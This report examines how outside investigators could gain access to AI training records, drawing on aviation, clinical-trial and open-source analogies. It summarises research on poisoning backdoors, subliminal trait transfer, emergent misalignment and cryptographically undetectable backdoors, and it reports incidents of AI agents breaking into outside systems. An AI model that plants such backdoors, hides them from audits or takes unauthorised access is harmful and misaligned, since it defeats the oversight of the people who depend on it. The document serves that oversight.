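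### Custody of the evidence after a crash

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), contains the international rules for accident investigations. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex's statement that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". The country where the aircraft crashed normally investigates. Its investigator in charge controls the wreckage and recorders and has unrestricted access to all relevant evidence.

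The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative. These representatives see the same evidence and can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. Their countries can also comment on the draft report. If the investigators don't accept a comment, the country that made it can have it printed as an appendix, but it can't delete a finding. A country whose citizens died has weaker rights. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, its expert may visit the scene, see the factual information that the investigating country releases, and receive the final report.

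In the United States, the NTSB invites organisations to join an investigation as "parties" if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical experts. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The NTSB needs them because it can't employ a specialist on every part of every aircraft. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and may not release information from the investigation without the NTSB's approval. They can propose findings, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It can also subpoena records from a company that withholds them.

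Critics object that this arrangement shields companies. A manufacturer's engineers learn what the evidence shows long before the victims' families do, while the manufacturer prepares to defend itself in court. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND Corporation study for the NTSB, warned of this conflict of interest and advised the board to use more independent experts. The board's main safeguard is that it controls both the evidence and the report. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed unpublished details of the flight 1282 investigation with reporters, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation and barred it from asking questions at the public hearing.

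### The bargain over voice recordings

Voice recordings have stronger protection than other evidence. American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio, and the board publishes a transcript of only the parts relevant to the accident. In a lawsuit, a judge may order the release of more, but only after reviewing it privately and finding that the published parts are not enough for a fair trial. The board's report can't be used as evidence in a claim for damages. Annex 13 lets other countries release voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation only if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones.

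These rules are one side of a bargain in which pilots must accept a cockpit microphone and witnesses speak more openly than they would to a prosecutor. In return, investigators use the recording mainly to prevent future accidents, and the public gets an independent account of the causes.

The bargain was challenged in court after an Air Canada A320 landed short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm in March 2015, injuring about 25 people. Passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer Airbus and others. Airbus asked for the voice recording because the pilots could no longer recall everything they had said. Canada's accident-investigation board and the pilots' union objected that crews would speak less freely if courts could hear the recordings. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order giving the recording to the parties in the lawsuit under confidentiality restrictions. Secrecy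 doesn't always favour the company, since Airbus wanted disclosure here.

The protection for flight recordings covers people's words much more than measurements. The NTSB routinely publishes readings from the data recorder. An engineer who writes in a training log that the team skipped a test because it was late is in a similar position to a pilot, and might leave the sentence out if it could end a career. That is a reason to keep such entries from the public and limit their use in disciplinary cases, but not to withhold them from investigators. It doesn't apply to learning rates or reward scores.

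### Inspectors who can copy the file and block the sale

Clinical-trial regulators can inspect records without waiting for an accident. American rules require the sponsor and the clinic to let an authorised FDA inspector see, copy and verify any records of a trial at reasonable times. The clinic can withhold patients' names unless particular cases need closer study or the inspector has reason to think the records don't describe real patients or real results. If a company doesn't allow an adequate inspection, the FDA can refuse to approve its drug. The company then can't sell it, so inspectors rarely have to argue for access.

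An FDA employee who reveals a trade secret learned in an inspection can face criminal penalties, so companies can show the agency their manufacturing methods without disclosing them to competitors.

This confidentiality can leave readers of published research unaware of serious problems. Charles Seife, in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), traced 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, such as falsified data. Only three of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems. The regulator could take them into account in its own decisions, but doctors who read the other articles could not. If an AI regulator inspects training records in confidence, it should at least publish its conclusion and any serious faults it found.

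### Logs that anyone can read

Anyone can download the source code and build record of an open-source Debian package, or search a public log such as Rekor, without permission. Nobody can withdraw access from a reader who finds something embarrassing. The outside researchers who noticed the TanStack attack within 20 minutes didn't have to ask anyone for access.

This works because most of the material was already public. Even so, a Sigstore signature tied to an email address puts that address in a public log, and it can't be removed later because the log is append-only. Most of a training record is too sensitive to publish, although a trainer could publish hashes of it.

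Hashes of short entries can also reveal what the entries say. Suppose a trainer publishes the hash of an entry that reads "learning rate 0.0003". A competitor can hash a few thousand plausible values and see which one matches. The trainer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and can later give the verifier both the entry and the number to check against the hash.

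### What a reviewer could carry away

Apollo Research, which wants outside experts to assess training runs, divides the secrets in a training record by how easily they could leak. Diffuse information is valuable only in bulk. A competitor would gain little from a few training texts or chains of thought from the model, but could use millions of them to train an imitation. Concentrated information, such as the model's architecture, the details of an algorithm, or the source of the reinforcement-learning tasks, fits into a few sentences.

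Limits on copying protect information that is spread across a lot of data, such as a model's weights. A reviewer can work on the trainer's own machines, which restrict how much data may leave. If the limit is 100 megabytes a day, copying an 810-gigabyte set of weights would take 22 years. But the whole log of engineers' decisions could fit in 100 megabytes, and a reviewer could memorize its most valuable lines. For such concentrated information, Apollo can offer only the usual non-disclosure agreement.

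Outsiders with access to confidential material can also attract thieves. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers had systematically probed its public systems in early May 2026. The attackers seemed to be after money and may have been seeking access to frontier models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the episode is still a reason to have reviewers work on the trainer's machines and take away as little data as possible.

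### Building up access in stages

Apollo suggests starting with tests of intermediate checkpoints. In the most restricted version, the assessor sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the results. A developer could start this immediately, but the assessor can't follow up on a surprising answer and has to trust the developer to run the tests properly. If the assessor can query the checkpoints directly, it can adapt its questions. Either way, the assessor needs to see many raw chains of thought, so the limits on copying still matter.

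For the training data, Apollo has three ideas for limiting what a developer risks:

- **Narrow slices.** The two sides find two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, for example because the later one mentions its graders far more often. The developer shares only the data used between them.
- **Outdated runs.** The two sides work out their methods on an old training run, whose secrets are worth less to competitors.
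- **Graders run by the trainer.** The assessor writes instructions for a model that scores the training data, for instance for signs that the model was playing along with its training. The developer runs the grader and returns the scores, and perhaps the highest-scoring examples.

All three would suit a pilot project better than an audit of a trainer that may be dishonest. A slice is informative only if the assessor helps choose it, and an old run may reveal little about the current model. Apollo admits that an assessor will almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good grading instructions.

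Apollo expects reviews of the developer's decisions to be much easier to arrange than data inspections, because the developer could share a redacted log. That may be too optimistic, because the log is dense with information and a developer that removes every trade secret could also remove the reason for a suspicious change. The aviation model, in which the reviewer reads everything but the public sees less, would work better here.

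Developers are also reluctant to open their most valuable records to assessors who lack proven methods, but assessors can't develop those methods without access. Timing should be less of an obstacle. Tests of a finished model can delay its release, but Apollo points out that assessors could examine a training run while it is under way.

### Asking questions of a dataset nobody may see

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has tried a version of this with OpenMined, which develops software for working with private data. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. An outside evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained information about three biological agents. Fairly harmless agents, such as the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, stood in for dangerous pathogens.

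The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real dataset but none of its contents. It wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it for review. EleutherAI approved the code, ran it on the real dataset, inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents.

The search ranked documents by keywords, giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. For "subtilis", 79% of the documents it returned were relevant, and it found 79% of the relevant documents in the dataset. For RSV, a respiratory virus, only 11% of the returned documents were relevant, and the search missed 40% of the relevant ones. For influenza, it missed 43%. A better search method would probably help, and the trial was meant to test the procedure, not the search. But an evaluator working on a real developer's dataset wouldn't know how much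 the search had missed, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure a method's accuracy on other data beforehand.

The procedure protects the data holder well. It includes a review of the code, since a malicious program could hide private text in its results, and a later review of the results themselves. The evaluator gets much less protection, because a dishonest developer could reject an awkward query, run it on a cleaned copy of the dataset or invent the answer. EleutherAI and OpenMined left the problem of proving the results genuine for future work. Publishing a hash of the dataset would make it harder to substitute another one, and a trusted execution environment or a zero-knowledge proof could show that the approved program had run on the data matching that hash.

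### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed example of outside access to an AI company's internal records comes from a security incident. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both non-profits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

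They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI asked them to add. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. They could question staff and ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

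OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It also supplied a separate store of messages between the agents, which the investigators used to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

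OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could understand and check. With these added, they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message store. Without a second record to compare, they might have believed that the first selection contained most of the evidence. A verifier of AI training could run a similar test by picking random steps from the published hashes and asking for the matching rollouts and batches.

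The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, although OpenAI had publicly described related incidents during training since May. The investigation is therefore a useful precedent for opening logs to investigators, but hardly for opening training records.

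OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an adequate description, and they wrote that it hadn't, except where noted. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

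OpenAI saw the outsiders' drafts, but they did not see OpenAI's account before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page document and the outsiders' 91-page one came out on the same day.

The terms drew criticism in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators again, and asked for "NTSB-level access". Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first records proved inadequate. The extra visits made the findings much more reliable, but the investigators had no right to them. The NTSB also has to protect trade secrets, but after hearing a company's objections it can publish the information anyway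 if health or safety requires it.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows employees to share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which included the fourth incident.

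### Invitations and legal rights at the end of 2026

Voluntary access became more common during 2026. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the redactions in the public version were justified, which gave readers an outside opinion on the material they couldn't see. In October, METR announced that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

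In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see records as the company makes them instead of relying on a selection assembled months later. The value of the pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators, which parts of the training record they may open, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Unless a contract or law settles those points, the company can change the terms or end the arrangement.

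Individual members of Congress can ask a company for information, but only a committee or the full chamber can issue a subpoena. When members asked Anthropic for information about its incidents, it was unwilling to provide it. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they called this unwillingness "deeply concerning" and asked whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools, and give them to incident investigators on request. Like the members' request, this recommendation currently has no legal force.

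American state laws have done more to require disclosure than to give auditors access to records. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they use outside assessors. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports, but these won't give an auditor access to the training record either. Even a law that requires audits may provide little access if the auditor only has to check that a company followed its own safety framework. To give auditors access to the training record, the law would have to name the datasets, checkpoints and logs they may examine.

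The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The officials and experts must keep trade secrets confidential.

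These powers resemble the FDA's, but providers don't need the Commission's approval before they sell a model, so a provider's refusal to give access doesn't automatically keep the model off the market. The Commission could ask for intermediate checkpoints or rollouts as further information, but it would have to show that it needs them to check compliance. The provider may also have deleted them already.

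## Finding causes in a complete record

If the European Commission obtained every checkpoint, dataset and rollout from a training run, and all of them were genuine, its experts would know what happened at each step but might still not know why the model behaves as it does. Investigators in the older fields also have to infer causes from records, but they have more to help them do it.

Flight data come in physical units, and engineers have a well-tested theory of flight. If a recorder shows that the elevators (hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down) moved by three degrees, an engineer can calculate how the aircraft should have responded and compare that with what it did. Investigators can also simulate a suspected failure and see whether it reproduces a recorded dive.

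Doctors have no comparably exact theory of the body, so they rely on trial design. If chance decides which patients get the drug, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a large difference in their health probably comes from the drug. Researchers also fix their analysis plan in advance so that they can't search the results for whichever comparison looks best. Programmers can read source code, in which every instruction has a defined effect. Compiled code is much harder to read, but its instructions also have defined effects, so analysts could reverse-engineer the xz backdoor's hidden code once someone had noticed it.

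A model's weights have no units, and nobody can read them like code. No theory predicts how a given batch of text will change the model's output a month later. A single training run is also a poor experiment, like one patient who took a drug and recovered. But unlike a doctor, a trainer can start twice from the same checkpoint and change only one thing. Most of what researchers know about causes in training comes from such comparisons.

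### EgyptAir flight 990

Even good data and a good theory can leave a cause in dispute. On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people aboard. Egypt had the right to investigate because the aircraft was registered there and fell into international waters, but it asked the American NTSB to take over. Both flight recorders worked until the engines stopped and the power went out.

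According to the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), the captain went to the toilet at 1:48 am and left the relief first officer alone at the controls. About a minute and a half later the autopilot disconnected. Eight seconds after that, the throttles moved to idle, and then the elevators pitched the nose down. The relief first officer repeated quietly, "I rely on God." The captain came back and asked what was happening. Soon after, the left elevator moved to raise the nose while the right one moved to lower it.

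The NTSB used the measurements to rule out mechanical explanations. The throttles had moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, so somebody must have moved them by hand. None of the four mechanical failures the board examined in depth matched the recorded movements, and pilots consistently regained control in simulator tests of those failures. The board concluded that the relief first officer had put the aircraft into the dive, and that the elevators split because he kept pushing while the captain pulled.

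The Egyptian investigators disagreed. Learmount compared the two accounts in *Flight International* in 2002 and reported that the Egyptians had proposed 18 possible failures and thought many of the tests went beyond what the simulator could reproduce. They thought a double failure in the mechanism that drives the right elevator was plausible, although they couldn't confirm it. They also thought the elevators might have split because the right one broke away as the aircraft approached the speed of sound. They gave more weight to some thumps before the dive and to an unidentified voice that seemed to say "control it".

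The American explanation is better supported, since the NTSB tested alternatives and the Egyptian team could only call its own explanation plausible. But neither country was neutral, because the Egyptian state owned the airline and the aircraft was American-made. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but said it had not determined the reason for them.

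A training log can also record what someone did without recording why. It may show that an engineer added a dataset of polite examples the day after an alarming test result, but the entry would look the same whether the engineer was trying to fix the problem or to hide it.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Experiments with planted causes give a better idea of how hard the search would be, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random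 tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

They scored the attack by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the increase ended up above 200 for models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Model size made little difference, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one in 620,000.

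If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, that model's dataset would contain about 155 million documents. An investigator who knows the trigger could find all 250 poisoned ones with a text search. Without the trigger, the investigator would have to notice 250 strange documents among 155 million. Gibberish is fairly easy to filter out, but an attacker with a subtler aim could write documents that look normal.

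Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released in 2023 with its code, checkpoints and optimizer states. They took the halfway checkpoint of the version with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When the attack succeeded, phrases similar to the trigger did not cause the switch, so testers could try them and see nothing wrong.

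These experiments also bear on random checks of training steps. A dishonest trainer might try to evade such checks by putting all its undeclared data into one batch. But when poisoned examples made up a large share of each batch, the model needed to see more of them before it learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If they are right, a trainer who uses only one batch may avoid detection but fail to plant the backdoor.

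The results cover simple behaviours and models much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show that 250 documents are enough to teach a large commercial model something as complicated as sabotage. Further training on clean data also weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader who came across one of those poisoned documents would see something odd. The same reader may find nothing odd in the lists of numbers that passed one model's preference for owls to another, an effect called subliminal learning.

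In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that the effect depends heavily on how the second model is trained. They told a model with seven billion weights to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 25,800 of the sequences. When they adjusted all the weights, the copy named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time. When they used the same data but low-rank fine-tuning with the smallest possible add-on, it did so 87% of the time.

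In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect strongest with medium-sized add-ons and absent when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), but they had compared all sizes at one learning rate. Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size and found that the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. The trait also passed strongly when they trained all the weights with 500,000 sequences.

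That correction doesn't affect another earlier finding, by Nief and colleagues, that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's question. In one case, a model mentioned the wolf in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher that had merely been told to like something passed the preference on in only one of four models tested. An auditor therefore can't judge from a dataset alone whether it is safe to train on. The training record also has to contain the settings, the base model and the system prompt.

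In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on behaviour more worrying than a fondness for cats. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of the prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names. In another experiment, they steered the teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. A student trained only on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before this training. Students trained on numbers from teachers not steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

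In these two experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers the teacher wrote. A trainer who archived only the text would lose some of that information.

Nobody could work out the rule about women's names by reading the number sequences. But a good training record would identify the model that wrote them, and an investigator could then examine that teacher model, which follows the rule more reliably than the student. Biases are also easier to detect when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe a related type of experiment in which the teacher answers everyday questions and a filter removes any mention of its favourite subject. They report that people and language models can often still spot the bias by reading the answers.

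### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes harmful data are easy to see, but their effect on the model is surprising. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and the resulting model stayed well behaved. The code was just as insecure in both datasets, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have found no difference between them.

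Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the same effect in four open models by fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples, and control runs used sound advice on the same subjects. On unrelated questions, between 17% and 35% of responses from the models trained on bad advice were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% from the controls. This is strong evidence that the bad advice caused the misalignment.

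Vetter and colleagues then looked for the origin of the behaviour. One theory is that fine-tuning strengthens villainous characters the model already learned from its pre-training texts. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that seemed to correspond to such characters. Artificially strengthening a single pattern made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

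The next test contradicted that apparent explanation. Fine-tuning on the documents they had found did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Evidently the form or wording of the text mattered as well as its subject matter.

A better training record would have made this a fairer test. The developers of the four models had not disclosed their pre-training data, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a substitute collection. The fine-tuning record alone would not have given a full explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions they would later answer badly.

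### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In these experiments the cause was at least somewhere in the data. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the cause can also lie outside it.

One construction adds a signature check to a classifier, such as a program that decides on loans. If small details of an application encode a valid digital signature, the program reverses its decision. Only someone with the secret key can write such an application. As long as nobody can forge signatures, people who can only submit applications have no feasible way to find one that the program decides differently from a version without the check. But someone who examined the program's internals might notice the check.

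In their stronger result, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The main proof concerns a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers, so training adjusts only what comes after it. An honest trainer draws these numbers from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern and then runs the normal training procedure on clean data. Telling the two distributions apart without knowing the pattern would mean solving a problem closely related to those that protect some modern encryption, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists.

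The proof doesn't cover large language models, whose trainers adjust every layer. It is still relevant to what a training record should contain, because the dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers, and a search of the dataset would find nothing wrong. If the verifier supplies the random seed, or the seed comes from a hash of the dataset as Choi and colleagues propose, the trainer can't choose the numbers freely, and a replay from that seed would expose any substitution. Goldwasser and colleagues also say that verifying the training helps against this attack only if someone ensures that the randomness is genuine. Their theorem is a good reason to keep a training record and not rely on inspecting the finished model.

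### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples caused a behaviour. Let $B(D)$ be how often a model shows the behaviour after training on dataset $D$. The effect of a group of examples $S$ is then

$$B(D) - B(D \setminus S)$$

where $D \setminus S$ is the dataset without that group. Measuring this directly means retraining the model for every group one wants to test. Most methods instead estimate it from the gradients or the internal activity that each example produces.

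Even the exact effect of removing data can mislead an investigator. Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned documents like those of Souly and colleagues. Removing any one of them would change nothing, and removing half would leave 250, which are still enough for the backdoor. An investigator who tested each half separately would therefore conclude that neither caused the backdoor, although together they are the whole cause.

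*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a more successful trace, on a developer's actual training data. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tended to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless extra instruction. The researchers looked for the cause in a late stage of training that used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Their method ranked all the pairs by how closely they were linked to the behaviour. This took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30, compared with $320 for ranking the pairs by gradients and $500 for having a language model judge them.

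The researchers then altered the dataset according to the ranking, retrained the model from the checkpoint saved before that stage, and collected 100 answers to each of 120 test prompts. Removing the highest-ranked pairs cut the harmful answers by more than half. Because the rest of the procedure stayed the same, this is good evidence that those pairs helped cause the behaviour. It doesn't give an error rate for individual pairs, because some of the removed pairs may have been harmless. The remaining harmful answers presumably had other causes.

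Measuring how often a method misidentifies causes requires planting a known cause. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 clean ones and fine-tuned a model on the result. Nearly 100% of the examples their method flagged were harmful. But the search was easy because one example in 20 was harmful. A method that wrongly flags one clean example in 1,000 would raise about five false alarms in this dataset. Among 155 million pre-training documents, it would raise 155,000, and the 250 poisoned documents would be hidden among them.

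Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, the subject of *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026). Removing one rollout changes the model and therefore every rollout it generates afterwards.

### Comparing neighbouring checkpoints

An investigator can also start from the checkpoints and find out when a behaviour appeared. If a run has 200 evenly spaced checkpoints and the behaviour stays once it has appeared, the investigator can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About eight tests are enough to narrow the change to the 0.5% of training data between two neighbouring checkpoints. If the behaviour comes and goes, as Apollo Research expects signs of scheming to do, the investigator may have to test all 200.

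Finding the right interval doesn't always reveal the cause. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over the run, each interval contains only one or two of them. The backdoor starts to work when the model has seen enough of them, so an investigator who blamed only the documents in the interval where it appears would miss the earlier ones that helped cause it.

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of two versions of a model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference between a model's activity before and after. Such comparisons need a baseline, because successive checkpoints are bound to resemble each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises an earlier argument for relying on this resemblance without showing how similar the checkpoints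 would have been anyway.

The most convincing check is to train twice from the earlier checkpoint, once with the suspect data and once without, and to repeat both runs with several random seeds. This is the closest that training comes to a clinical trial. It requires most of the training record, so outsiders have done such work mainly on openly recorded models. Pythia made it possible for pre-training, and the OLMo family has extended it to later stages. With OLMo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute also published the data and checkpoints behind a model that reasons at length before it answers. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

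### Whether an unreadable record is worth keeping

A sceptic could object that trainers would be storing petabytes of material that nobody can interpret. Auditors would not notice the 250 poisoned documents, and they would learn nothing from reading the number sequences.

Many disputes, though, are about facts that can be established without understanding the model. A court may want to know whether a trainer used a certain book, or a regulator may want to know how much computation a run took. The certificates that Liu and Sharma designed can show whether a particular text was in the data. The recorders of flight 990 were useful in this way too, because the two countries agreed on the path the aircraft had flown and argued only about its cause, which they never settled.

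There is also good evidence that stored material becomes more useful as methods improve. In 2025, Souly and colleagues tested poisoning on checkpoints that EleutherAI had published two years earlier for other purposes. Because another team had released its number sequences, Feng and colleagues could use them to repeat the disputed comparison of add-on sizes and show that the learning rate was the cause.

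Whether a record narrows the search for a cause depends on what the investigator already knows. In the OLMo 2 case, the researchers knew the behaviour and the likely stage of training, and they spent $30 on computing to get a ranking they could test. Developers' employees have told Apollo that they think most failures have a local cause in the data, and this case fits that view. The record would help much less in finding a trigger that nobody has guessed or a cause spread thinly over the whole run.

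The claim that records deter misconduct has the least support. None of these experiments measured whether trainers behave better when they know that someone may examine their records. The closest evidence comes from clinical trials, where many researchers switched their main outcome despite public registration. In AI training, records would probably deter some offences more than others. A simple text search could expose a trainer that used pirated books, but one that planted a subtle backdoor could hand over the complete dataset and expect nobody to find the backdoor.
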